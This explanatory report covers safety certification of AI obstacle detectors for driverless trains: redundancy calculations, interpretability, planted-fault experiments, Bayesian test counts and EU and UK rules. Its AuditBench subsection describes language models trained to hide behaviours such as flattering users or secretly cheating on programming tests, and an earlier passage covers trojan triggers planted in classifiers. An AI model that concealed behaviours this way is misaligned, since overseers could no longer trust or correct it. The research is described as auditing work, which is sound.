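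The project added a section to the technical safety report to disclose dangerous failures that engineers found in tests but could not correct. The assessors call it "Section 2½" because it belongs between the section on correct functional operation and the one on the effects of faults. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually repair the faulty line, but retraining a network to detect people behind a fence might make it worse at detecting people on a platform.

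Interpretability evidence could be useful in that section, although the assessors do not propose this. Suppose a detector misses 12 of 1,000 people in a test. If an analysis shows, and further tests confirm, that all 12 were partly hidden by the same type of fence, the supplier can restrict the train's speed near such fences. If the cause remains unknown, the supplier cannot predict where the next miss is likely, and the speed restriction may have to cover the whole line.

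Both assessors also found that they spent less time checking conformity with rules and more time judging an argument specific to one system. Röhrig concludes that the result depends strongly on the assessor's expertise, and that the project's approach cannot simply be transferred to other applications.

### Taking some of the burden off the network

The planned architecture combines cameras and laser scanners with several learned detectors and one that uses no AI, so that no single network has to meet the whole target. The non-AI detector could, for instance, look for any group of laser points above the rails, whatever the object is.

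If the train reacts when either of two detectors reports an obstacle, it misses only those obstacles that both miss. The chance of this is

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If the misses are unrelated, ρ is 0, and if both detectors always miss the same obstacles, it is 1. The table assumes that each detector misses 5%.

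| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Meets the 1% target? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 1.20% | No |
| 0.5 | 2.63% | No |
| 1 | 5.00% | No |

Two fairly poor detectors can meet the target together, but only if the correlation between their failures is below about 0.16. A supplier therefore has to do more than show that the detectors use different sensors. Fog affects both cameras and laser scanners, and any detector that looks for upright shapes will have difficulty with a person lying flat.

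Braking when either detector reports an obstacle also increases false alarms. If each detector raises two a day, the train may brake unnecessarily up to four times a day. Braking only when both agree would remove most false alarms, but the train would miss 9.75% of obstacles if the detectors' misses were unrelated. Meller and colleagues combine the two rules to balance safety against availability.

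The component that merges the detections, called fusion, also updates the estimated position of each object and the confidence that it exists. One of its methods, the Dempster–Shafer rule, combines evidence from several sources. If two detectors each assign 0.8 to "there is an object" and leave 0.2 undecided, the combined value is

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96.

Agreement between the two detectors is a reasonable basis for higher confidence if they provide separate evidence. If both have reacted to the same reflection on a wet rail, the system's confidence rises without any new evidence.

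Monitors check the system while it runs. In safe.trAIn, one examines the fusion output, and another checks whether the list of objects makes sense and changes continuously. The second could raise an alarm if a person 100 m ahead disappeared from one image to the next. But if no detector ever finds the person, the list shows no sudden change to trigger that alarm. When the system recognises a situation as novel, Zeller and colleagues suggest switching to a safe state and sending the data back for the next version.

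The project's own account suggests that this redundancy remained largely a plan. Meller and colleagues describe the architecture as including both AI and conventional detection, but the detectors they list for the prototype all use AI. Röhrig states that the project considered dissimilar paths but did not implement them, and that it was unclear whether combining the components improved overall performance.

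### Could explanations show that detectors fail independently?

Interpretability might help with the weakest point of this architecture, the assumption that detectors do not share blind spots. The following is an argument, because safe.trAIn reports no experiment on this.

Testing is the most direct way to measure shared misses. Suppose a camera detector and a laser detector each miss 50 of the same 1,000 people, and 4 people are missed by both. If the misses were unrelated, the detectors would share about 2.5 on average, so 4 is not unusual. Without knowing how either detector works, the supplier could also be 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below about 0.92% for people like those in the test.

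This result applies only to people like those in the test. Suppose all 1,000 were standing or walking. Switching off internal features might show that both detectors rely on a tall, narrow outline. Engineers would then have good reason to test the detectors on people lying down, and might find that both miss most of them. The correlation could be close to 1 for people lying down even if it is close to 0 for people standing.

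Finding that the two detectors rely on different features would be less useful than finding that they share one. If the camera detector relies on legs and the laser detector on height, those weaknesses differ, but the detectors may still share others. Both networks might have learned from the same wrongly labelled recordings, or receive a wrong position from the same clock. An interpretability analysis can reveal a common cause but cannot rule out all common causes. It could therefore support joint tests and an analysis of shared hardware and data in a claim of independence, but not replace them.

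Explanations add less when one detector is conventional, because engineers can read its rules and work out which obstacles it will miss, such as anything lower than 30 cm. They can then test the network on those obstacles. Interpretability adds most when both detectors are learned, which is also when the architecture provides less protection.

### Explanations in other rail projects

SAFEXPLAIN, a European project that exchanged information with safe.trAIn, also combined learned components with conventional safety software. AI-on-Demand Platform described the project's plans for its railway case in December 2023. Deep-learning components would detect and locate people and objects on the line ahead and around the doors. The project would then check whether its safety architecture was viable for fully autonomous trains. The suggestion that explainability may help convince certification authorities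 was still an expectation, not a result.

Starting with doors would be easier than starting with the track, because the camera is close to the passenger, the train is standing still and the background hardly changes. A map of a coat caught in a door would contain thousands of pixels, and engineers could stage the situation hundreds of times a day. Success with doors would provide little evidence about performance on a person 600 m down the line.

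The German project KI-LOK put less weight on explanations. Zeller and Schnitzer summarise the method of Roßbach and colleagues (2024) as four activities: describing the domain in a structured vocabulary, generating test cases, evaluating the AI component and monitoring it in service. The evaluation could include an explanation method, but the method has no separate activity for understanding causes. Zeller and Schnitzer object that it is unclear whether the resulting safety case would be complete. This objection is fair, but it also applies to the Landscape.

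Tonk and colleagues (2023), at the French research institute Railenium, developed a method that organises safety work on autonomous trains at three levels: the whole train, the systems that use machine learning and the learned software component. A finding that a network relies on the rails is evidence only about the learned component. To support a claim about the whole train, the supplier must also show that the perception system uses the track outline correctly and that the train brakes in time.

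The next table compares the projects by what explanations were supposed to do.

| Project | Role of explanations | Did they carry a safety claim? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| safe.trAIn | One of five pillars | They were meant to, but the attribution maps did not convince the assessors |
| SAFEXPLAIN | Help to show that AI-based sensors are properly trained | Planned in 2023 |
| KI-LOK | Possible part of the evaluation | Not as a separate part of the argument |
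| AutomatedTrain | Information for the control centre | No, because its safety functions use no AI |

In safe.trAIn, explanations were more successful as an aid to development. The concept tests suggested which images to add before retraining, and a wrong suggestion would mainly have wasted time. Explanations used in a safety case need much stronger support, because a wrong one could lead an assessor to approve a detector that misses people.

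Later projects have adopted other parts of safe.trAIn. Meller and colleagues report that R2DATO, the European research project on train automation, accepted the high-level architecture as a reference, and that AutomatedTrain reused work on the ODD. After an automatic stop, the AutomatedTrain vehicle sends the control centre details of the situation, including the object's position, to help staff decide whether to continue. Digitale Schiene Deutschland says this decision is left to people because, at present, a person can get the train moving again more reliably and quickly than the technical system can.

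## Whether interpretability finds faults, and how much testing it could replace

Röhrig objected that the meaning of attribution maps depends too much on who looks at them. A supplier could respond by treating interpretability as an inspection method and measuring its detection rate and false alarms on networks with and without planted faults.

### Planting faults on purpose

The model for such a trial is error seeding, which EN 50716 recommends for checking whether a set of software tests is good enough. CENELEC gives this rule for reading the result:

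found seeded errors / all seeded errors = found real errors / all real errors.

If the tests find 15 of 20 planted errors and 6 real ones, the program probably had 8 real errors, so 2 remain. This estimate is valid only if the planted errors resemble the real ones in type and position. CENELEC also warns that finding every planted error may just mean they were too easy to find.

A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so engineers plant a fault in it through the training data. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), researchers added a coloured block, with one colour per class, to between 0% and 100% of each class's training images, in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained a separate classifier at each rate. The classifiers relied more on the block as more of the images contained it. A good explanation method should show that reliance growing across the 11 classifiers. A rail supplier could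 run the same test by varying the share of people in its training images who wear reflective vests.

The engineers also have to check that each network learned the fault. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes five misleading sounds planted in training data. The classifiers learned to rely on only four of them. Without that check, an inspector who correctly reported nothing for the fifth would seem to have missed a fault.

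Seeding a program with 20 errors leaves the rest of it unchanged, but seeding a network by training it on altered data produces a new network. The detection rate measured on that new network therefore does not strictly apply to the component in the safety case.

### Experiments with people, 2022 to 2024

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three cues in image classifiers: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class associated with that cue, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

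They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants knew which cues to look out for. The table gives the median answers for the faulty network.

| What participants saw | Not warned about cues | Warned about cues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
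| Concept tests (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but a median of 3 is not a rejection. Only people who had been warned and saw concept tests rejected the faulty network. On this evidence, a concept test for vests could help an assessor who already suspects a problem with vests, but would do little for one with no specific suspicion. The blurred background was hard to detect, even with methods that tested for it explicitly. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect cues nobody knew about.

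In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. Trojans are hidden triggers that make a network give a particular wrong answer. One trojan made the network label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. Four triggers were small patches, four were everyday objects, and four were styles that changed the whole picture, such as a wood grain.

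The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained a patch trigger. Most were little or no better than a simple edge filter at locating it. They then tried nine tools that generate pictures from the network itself, and asked 1,000 people to pick the trigger from eight options. People using the best single tool were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. None of the tools helped people identify the style triggers.

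Such methods can improve quickly. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one entry to this follow-up competition beat the 49% record. The organisers had also planted four secret object triggers. Five entries made 20 guesses in total at these, 15 of them correct, and two entries found all four.

However, the entrants knew there were four secret triggers, all natural objects, whereas an assessor does not know how many faults a detector has, or of what kind. One of the two perfect entries, TextCAVs, also compared the faulty network with a clean one to see which concepts mattered only to the faulty one, but a rail supplier has no version of its detector that is certain to be free of faults. Styles remained hard to find, which matters for railways because snow and dusk also change the whole image.

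### Do the maps accuse sound networks too?

The false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate, because an inspector who declared every network faulty would detect every faulty one. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) measured the false alarm rate for five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation.

Researchers trained classifiers on 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to tell them apart. In a second version it appeared on half of each, so it did not help, and a third had no watermark. Classifiers trained on the first version came to rely on the watermark, as shown by the fall in their accuracy score (area under the ROC curve) from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where it no longer helped.

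The maps barely reflected this. When a test picture had a watermark, that area received about twice the average importance, whatever data the classifier was trained on. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, and whether it had been useful in training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most importance in the maps for classifiers trained on pictures without watermarks.

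A reflective vest, like a watermark, is made to stand out. If an inspector flagged a detector whenever the map highlighted a vest, the inspector would probably flag good detectors almost as often as faulty ones. However, Clark and colleagues used the methods' default settings and ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. A map that kept this distinction might do better, but the supplier would have to show that it did.

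Other recent results are more encouraging. In the audio experiment, the researchers identified three of the four faults clearly and the fourth vaguely, describing the wind cue as a "continuous sound". They raised no false alarms. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines attribution maps over named parts of many images, and reports finding planted shortcuts that appeared in only a small share of the images. This ability would suit railways, where the dangerous cases are rare.

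Somebody still has to decide whether an unusual finding is a fault. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out that unusual behaviour inside a network may be valid but rarely needed. A feature that responds only to people lying down would look odd in a data set full of standing people, and removing it would be a serious mistake.

Interpretability is worse at finding natural faults than planted ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that current methods have significant difficulty finding misleading correlations, and that sparse autoencoders often return nothing useful on data unlike the training data.

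### Hidden behaviours in language models

In the largest recent experiment of this type, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

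With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings of texts and collected the continuations, without looking inside the model being tested. Tools that read or altered the model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points for the models trained more robustly against confessing.

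Part of the problem was false leads. One tool pushed models towards honesty but often made them report faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate with it fell to 22.3%. In other cases the tool worked but the agent drew the wrong conclusion. For example, a sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming contests in a model that secretly cheated on programming tests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles.

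These percentages do not carry over to a rail detector. Nobody can prompt a detector to continue a text. A detector has also not been trained to hide its faults, which should make inspection easier. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model narrowly on one behaviour may leave clearer traces than faults that emerge gradually. A detector's dependence on vests would build up over all of its training.

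The detection rate depends on how the fault was planted, and this probably does carry over to signalling. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that, for one tool, planted quirks tended to be easier to recover from models that scored better on a general knowledge test, with a rank correlation of 0.76. A supplier should therefore plant the same fault in several ways and quote the lowest detection rate instead of the average.

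The successful use of varied prompts also has an equivalent in vision. A team could generate thousands of pictures with different clothing, postures and weather to see where the detector fails. Interpretability would have to outperform this ordinary testing to justify its cost.

### What a run of clean tests shows

Testing has the advantage that its strength is easy to calculate. If a detector misses a share p of obstacles, it passes n independent tests without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that p is below 1%, safe.trAIn's target, a supplier needs enough tests that a detector at exactly 1% would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

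0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

If a component passes 299 tests without a failure, the supplier can claim a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 1% at 95% confidence. A supplier who plans to allow one failure needs 473 tests to make the same claim.

Hourly rates are much harder to demonstrate. For a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the strict end of SIL 3, the same reasoning gives

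3.0 / 10⁻⁸ = 300 million hours

without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need 60 years. If a train meets one obstacle in 10,000 hours, those 300 million hours contain only about 30,000 encounters. A supplier could stage 100 a day and finish in ten months, but the result would then depend on the assumed encounter rate and on how closely the staged obstacles resembled real ones.

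The calculation assumes the tests are independent. If a team drives towards 30 dummies ten times each, it has 300 results, but the detector may respond the same way every time it approaches the same dummy. If it always does, there are only 30 independent tests, and they support a PFD below 9.5%, not below 1%.

It also assumes that the tests represent real operation, and they would not if the dummy always wore a vest. Inspecting the network might reveal that gap, but it would not show how often people on the line wear dark coats.

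### Adding what the assessor already believes

The figure of 299 leaves out everything the assessor knew before the tests. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge by starting with a prior, which is a probability for each possible PFD, and updating it with the test results. But few assessors could justify a complete prior. Thomas and Conrad make the related point that many arguments in safety cases for learned components are uncertain, and that this uncertainty needs explicit treatment.

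In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 50% confident that the probability of failure on demand is at most 0.1%". The method then uses the prior that fits this statement but gives the least support to the reliability claim. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) sets out the basic theorem and extends it to tests that may be correlated.

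Let θ be the prior confidence that the PFD is at most ε = 0.1%, and let the claim be that it is at most b = 1%. The worst-case prior has two parts:

- It puts the probability θ exactly at 0.1%. Of all the detectors that meet the goal, these are the least likely to pass every test.
- It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above 1%. Of all the detectors that violate the claim, these are the most likely to pass anyway.

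After n clean tests, the confidence in the claim is therefore

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

To make this at least 95%, the first part has to outweigh the second by 0.95/0.05 = 19 to 1. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − b)].

The denominator is ln(0.999/0.99) = 0.0090498. With a prior confidence of 50%, the numerator is ln 19 = 2.944, so n ≥ 325.4 and the supplier needs 326 clean tests. With a prior confidence of 90%, the numerator is ln(19/9) = 0.747, so n ≥ 82.6 and 83 clean tests are enough.

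| Prior confidence that PFD ≤ 0.1% | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence that PFD ≤ 1% |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 569 |
| 30% | 419 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 70% | 232 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

Starting with 50% prior confidence requires more tests than the 299 needed with no prior because the two results mean different things. The 299 tests limit the chance that a bad detector passes, while the Bayesian result is the probability that this detector is good. In the last row, an assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no tests, so the claim depends entirely on that assessor's opinion.

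A single miss can remove all confidence that a detector meets the 0.1% goal. In the worst case, every detector that meets the goal would have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of zero, so one miss would show that the tested detector is not among them. To keep any confidence after a miss, the assessor must also be able to say that the PFD is at least some minimum value. If that minimum is 0.01% and the prior confidence is 50%, the supplier needs 760 tests with one miss, compared with 326 with none.

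Salako and Zhao show that if an assessor doubts that test results are independent and starts with too little confidence, passing more tests can eventually *reduce* confidence in the system. This is because a detector whose successes come in streaks can pass a long series of tests and still fail often overall.

An assessor also cannot reuse the worst-case prior for a different claim. After 326 clean tests, the prior above gives an expected PFD of 0.145%, but another prior that also fits the assessor's statement gives 0.185%, so the first figure is too optimistic. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns about this mistake for autonomous vehicles. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, also describe this kind of conservatism as depending on the claim.

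### What would justify moving from 50% to 90%?

If interpretability evidence raised an assessor's confidence from 50% to 90%, it could save at most 243 tests here, reducing the number from 326 to 83. Salako and Muhammad give examples of evidence that can justify prior confidence: successful operation elsewhere, code that has already been analysed in detail, and the quality of the development process. Inspecting a network's internals could in principle also justify prior confidence, but the assessor would need numbers for how much confidence it justifies.

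Going from 50% to 90% means going from odds of 1:1 to odds of 9:1. By Bayes' rule, a clean inspection must then be nine times as likely for a detector that meets the 0.1% goal as for one that does not. If d is the share of bad detectors in which the inspection raises an alarm, and f the share of good ones, the ratio is

(1 − f) / (1 − d).

The next table starts from 50% and shows what a clean inspection would be worth.

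| Alarm for bad detectors (d) | Alarm for good detectors (f) | Ratio | New confidence | Clean tests needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 50% | 326 |
| 50% | 10% | 1.8 | 64% | 261 |
| 90% | 50% | 5 | 83% | 148 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 83 |

An inspection that finds half of the bad detectors would save 65 tests. In 2023, people using the best tool found the trojans about half the time. An inspection would have to find nine in ten bad detectors, with few false alarms, to save 243 tests.

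Even a detection rate of 90% for planted faults would not be enough, because d covers every reason for a high PFD. Perhaps only 30% of bad detectors have a shortcut like the planted ones, while the others are poor at long range or in fog. If the inspection finds 90% of the shortcuts and raises an alarm for 10% of the rest, d is only

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%.

The confidence then rises to 58% and the supplier still needs 292 tests.

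A proper calibration would need a set of detectors with natural faults and known PFDs, and inspectors who did not know which detectors were bad. To show with 95% confidence that an inspection finds at least 90% of bad detectors, the inspectors would have to find all of 29 bad detectors, or 45 of 46. Apparently no one has done such a calibration for any railway detector. The planted-fault studies do not supply one, because none of them relates its findings to a PFD.

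To establish that a detector is one of the good ones, with a PFD of at most 0.1%, the team would need 2,995 tests without a failure. All the detectors could share the same recorded scenes, but a supplier with 2,995 representative scenes has no need to save 243 tests. Calibration would be useful only if the results also applied to later detectors for which no such scenes existed. That is plausible for new versions of one design, but much less so for a different network from another supplier.

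Without a calibration, an assessor who moved from 50% to 90% after seeing good attribution maps would be replacing 243 tests with an impression.

### Finding faults and showing their absence

Code review, which railways have relied on for decades, can reveal defects but never show that there are none. Interpretability has the same limitation, which is a common objection to it. EN 50716 includes Fagan inspections, which are formal reviews for finding errors and omissions, with phases for planning, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. CENELEC does not require a supplier to prove that the reviewers found everything, or even to measure what share they found.

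The reply is fair as far as it goes. It would be a double standard to reject interpretability merely because it is incomplete. The objection is also too strong, because a clean inspection with a known detection rate does make a fault less likely. If there is a 20% chance that a network depends on vests, and an inspection finds 80% of such networks and wrongly accuses 10% of the others, a clean result lowers the chance to

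0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 5%.

But code reviewers can compare each line with a specification, and they know when they have read every line. Inspectors of a network can do neither, and nobody can say what it would mean to have read a whole network. Even a thorough code review does not replace the dynamic testing that EN 50716 requires at SIL 3 and SIL 4, so the comparison supports adding interpretability as a check but not removing tests.

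Interpretability can also save effort by suggesting where to test. Suppose a detector misses everyone lying under a tarpaulin, and such cases make up 0.5% of encounters. There is a 22% chance that 299 random tests would include no such case, and it would take 598 tests to be 95% sure of including one. If an analysis suggests that the detector relies on legs to detect people, an engineer may think to test it on someone under a tarpaulin and find the fault with a single test.

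The supplier can't count that test towards the 299, because someone chose it for being difficult. Correcting the fault would produce a new network, so the supplier would have to start the 299 again.

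## Who could accept the evidence, and what the standards committees are doing

Without a measured detection rate for inspections of rail detectors, people have to decide case by case how much interpretability evidence is worth. In the EU, several parties with different powers examine a new train before it carries passengers.

### From supplier to authorisation

Suppose a supplier builds a driverless regional train with a learned obstacle detector. The supplier's engineers switch off the detector's features that respond to reflective vests, and recall hardly falls. The supplier puts this result into the safety case as evidence that the detector does not depend on vests.

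The supplier or the railway then applies for authorisation. The applicant has to show that the train meets the EU's essential requirements, including those on safety. Detailed rules called technical specifications for interoperability (TSIs) cover many of these. For risks that neither the TSIs nor national rules cover, the applicant follows the common safety method.

| Who | What they decide | What they could do with the vest study |
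| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | What goes into the safety case | Rely on it or leave it out |
| Software Assessor and Independent Safety Assessor | Whether the evidence meets EN 50716 and EN 50129 | Accept it, refuse to count it or ask for more tests |
| Assessment body | Whether the applicant has managed the risks properly | Question any risk estimate that depends on it |
| Notified body | Whether the train meets the TSIs | Very little, unless a TSI calls for such evidence |
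| Authorising entity | Whether the train may go on the market | Ask questions about the assessors' reports or refuse authorisation |
| Railway | Whether and how to run the train | Set stricter operating conditions |

The EU's rail agency, ERA, authorises trains that will run in several member states. For a train that will run in only one, the applicant can apply to the national safety authority instead. *Revision of the ERA Regulation* (2026), a position paper from the European railways' association CER, lists safety certificates and the approval of trackside equipment among ERA's other tasks.

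The assessors have the most influence over whether the vest study counts, because they examine the technical evidence in detail. The authority works mainly from the application file and the other bodies' reports. If the assessors reject the study, the train can still pass, provided the remaining evidence is strong enough. But if the supplier had used the study to justify running 83 clean tests instead of 326, it would have to run the other 243.

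A supplier can often choose its assessor, and Röhrig found that the result for safe.trAIn depended strongly on the assessor's expertise. A supplier could therefore look for an assessor who finds attribution maps convincing. The authority offers some protection, but only if it notices how much of the safety case depends on the maps.

One assessor, Lucas Sanchez, has discussed AI publicly in an interview for Critical Software's *Industry Voices*. Sanchez is a branch director at CERTIFER, which works as both an Independent Safety Assessor and an assessment body. In the interview, Sanchez says the main risk is "overconfidence in AI outputs combined with a loss of visibility" into how the system makes decisions. Sanchez also considers the CENELEC standards largely goal-based and able to accommodate new technologies if the supplier has strong safety arguments, and advises suppliers to involve assessors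 early.

This suggests that Sanchez might be open to interpretability evidence, although he does not discuss it in the interview. But even under a flexible reading of EN 50716, traceability is mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Sanchez also wants AI to remain something that people "understand, supervise, and are always ready to override". An analysis before approval could help people understand the AI, but it would not help anyone override a driverless train in the seconds before it hits a person.

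Suppliers and railways have been more concerned with the cost of approval. In January the suppliers' association UNIFE (2026) supported the European Commission's aim of making vehicle authorisation cheaper and faster, but warned that the proposed changes might not fit existing EU rail law. In February the railways' association CER called for ERA to focus on cost efficiency and its core missions. Interpretability evidence adds work for suppliers and assessors, so suppliers will probably offer it only if it saves them other work or an assessor insists on it.

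### Great Britain

Great Britain kept the common safety method after leaving the EU, and the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) authorises new trains there. In its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026), ORR commits to working with the industry so that the regulator's expectations are clear and assurance processes "remain fit for purpose".

ORR's *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (29 May 2026) set an end-of-September deadline for clarifying the safety risks of AI and what the regulator expects. Railway PRO's *The UK is laying the groundwork for AI in the rail sector* reports that the plan also covers authorisation processes, the use of data and possible controlled trials.

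ORR would help suppliers most by clarifying whether it expects an explanation of how a network works or only test results. Engineers can analyse a network after training it, but they have to decide at the start whether to use a design that is easier to explain, such as safe.trAIn's three-layer person detector.

### How the AI Act reaches railways

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including many safety components of products. An obstacle detector would count as a safety component because its purpose is to prevent harm. A neural network that only optimises the timetable would not, unless its failure could endanger people.

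Most of the Act's duties nevertheless do not apply directly to trains. Annex I lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A. The interoperability directive, which governs the authorisation of trains, is in Section B, and only a few articles of the Act apply to products covered by that section.

The EU amended this arrangement in 2026. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* gives 24 July as the date of publication, and the new rules took effect three days later. Under European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the articles that apply to Section B products are:

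- the rule for classifying safety components as high-risk
- a new Article 60a on testing in real conditions
- the final articles, which amend other EU laws and set dates

The articles on regulatory sandboxes, where companies can develop and test AI under official supervision, apply only once the sector's own law includes the requirements for high-risk systems.

Article 106 of the AI Act links the Act to railways by adding a paragraph to the interoperability directive, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act. When the Commission adopts certain acts on AI safety components under that directive, including TSIs, the AI Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account". A TSI could therefore include a requirement about AI, which a notified body would then check.

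"Taken into account" would let the Commission copy a requirement, adapt it or decide that existing railway rules already achieve the same thing. The Commission also has no deadline. The amendment treats machinery more strictly. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but obliged the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

According to *Artificial Intelligence* by CRR, the Irish rail regulator, CRR already supervises the AI Act for cableways, whose EU law is in Section A, but is only preparing for possible wider duties in rail. The Act therefore imposes direct duties for a learned safety component in a cable car that it does not impose for the same component in a train.

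Even if the Commission copied the AI Act's requirements word for word, they would not oblige a supplier to analyse a network's internal features. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. For a driverless train, the user would be the railway. A clear list of the conditions in which the detector performs poorly might meet much of this requirement, and EN 50129 already has a place for such limits in its application conditions.

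Article 11 is more relevant to assessors because it requires technical documentation that lets authorities and notified bodies judge whether the system complies. A supplier could include interpretability results in that documentation, but test results and a description of the design might be enough.

Article 60a may help suppliers sooner. It lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in Section B products, under a plan agreed between the supplier and the national authority. The tests check the system against the high-risk requirements, including transparency. For instance, a supplier could measure how often control-centre staff make the right decision about a stopped train with and without an explanation from the system.

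### Amendment A1 to the software standard

The railway software standard, EN 50716, will probably change before the TSIs do, but not in a way that makes learned components easier to approve. The draft amendment, A1, comes from working group 28 of CENELEC's railway committee, TC 9X. It went out for comment in April 2026, with a deadline of 26 June.

The group decided at the outset to keep the changes broadly editorial. According to BSI's *NWIP EN 50716:2023/prA1 Railway Applications*, the proposal for the amendment, standards for AI in safety-critical fields such as railways are still at an early stage, so there are no widely accepted verification methods that EN 50716 could refer to. The group therefore did not want to relax the restrictions yet.

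This is a reasonable position for a safety committee, but suppliers have little reason to pay for developing the accepted methods the committee is waiting for while the technique is rated Not Recommended (NR). Publicly funded projects such as safe.trAIn are one way out, because they can develop and test methods without depending on train sales.

Most of the new material concerns AI tools that help people develop software. CENELEC gives examples such as generating code from a written specification, creating test cases and comparing test results with expected ones. According to the draft, Table A.3, which contains the NR rating, is for the architecture of functions that run in service. It does not apply directly to support tools or to the production of source code and application data.

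The distinction makes sense, because people can still read and trace the code that an AI tool writes, unlike a network's parameters.

The exception for application data would probably not cover those parameters, because the trained network itself runs in service and the draft discusses such networks under software architecture.

The draft could still help with one kind of interpretability evidence. Some methods use a second network, such as CLIP, to name the features inside the network being examined. A new note in the draft confirms that tools of all three classes, T1 to T3, may contain AI, so an assessor could not reject the labelling tool simply because Table A.3 gives machine learning an NR rating. The supplier would still have to justify the tool and the method.

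The draft also has advice on cloud-based tools whose models change over time. The supplier should record the model and data versions, and consider keeping a local copy. Without these precautions, an assessor who repeated an analysis three months later might get different labels for the same detector and have no way to find out why.

In the draft guidance, CENELEC keeps its view that people cannot analyse the structure of trained components, so a supplier who submits an analysis of a network's features is in effect disputing that view. But the guidance also states that existing techniques will need additions to cover machine learning, which leaves room for new evidence as long as the supplier offers it alongside the usual evidence.

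CENELEC has scheduled publication for 25 April 2027, and conflicting national standards would have to be withdrawn within 36 months. The NR rating will therefore probably remain for years. The previous full revision of the signalling software standard took 12 years, from 2011 to 2023. If the next one took as long, it would appear in 2035, two years after the date Siemens gives for full automation in Copenhagen.

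### German specifications from safe.trAIn

The safe.trAIn partners wanted to supply some of the missing standards. Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025), in the project's final report from the German standards body DIN, write that AI-based perception has had "no concrete norms, standards, or established development processes". The project produced two short specifications:

- DIN DKE SPEC 99002 (March 2025) defines terms for AI in railway applications.
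- DIN DKE SPEC 99004 (May 2025) sets out a taxonomy for describing the operational design domain (ODD) of automated trains.

Both could make interpretability evidence easier to assess, though neither is a method for testing explanations. If one supplier tests a detector in "poor light" and another at "dusk", an assessor could use a shared taxonomy to tell whether they tested the same condition. The micro-ODDs that Thomas and Conrad propose also need agreed characteristics, such as weather and time of day, before anyone can trace them to parts of a network. DIN SPEC 91516, on human driving performance, is relevant to how well the detector must perform rather than to how to explain it.

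DIN plans to present the two project specifications to TC 9X, the European committee behind amendment A1, and has contacted the German committee DKE/K 351. The German project entry for CENELEC's amendment also lists DKE/K 351, so the experts who comment on A1 for Germany should know about the project's results.

### What ISO and IEC have written about explanations

The most detailed guidance on explanations comes from outside the railway committees, in ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety. The report sets no requirements. India adopted it unchanged in June 2024 as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

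TR 5469 distinguishes transparency from explainability, which people often confuse. A system is transparent if the relevant people can get appropriate information about its internal processes. It is explainable if it can express the important factors behind its results in a way that people understand. Publishing all of a network's parameters would make it more transparent but barely more explainable.

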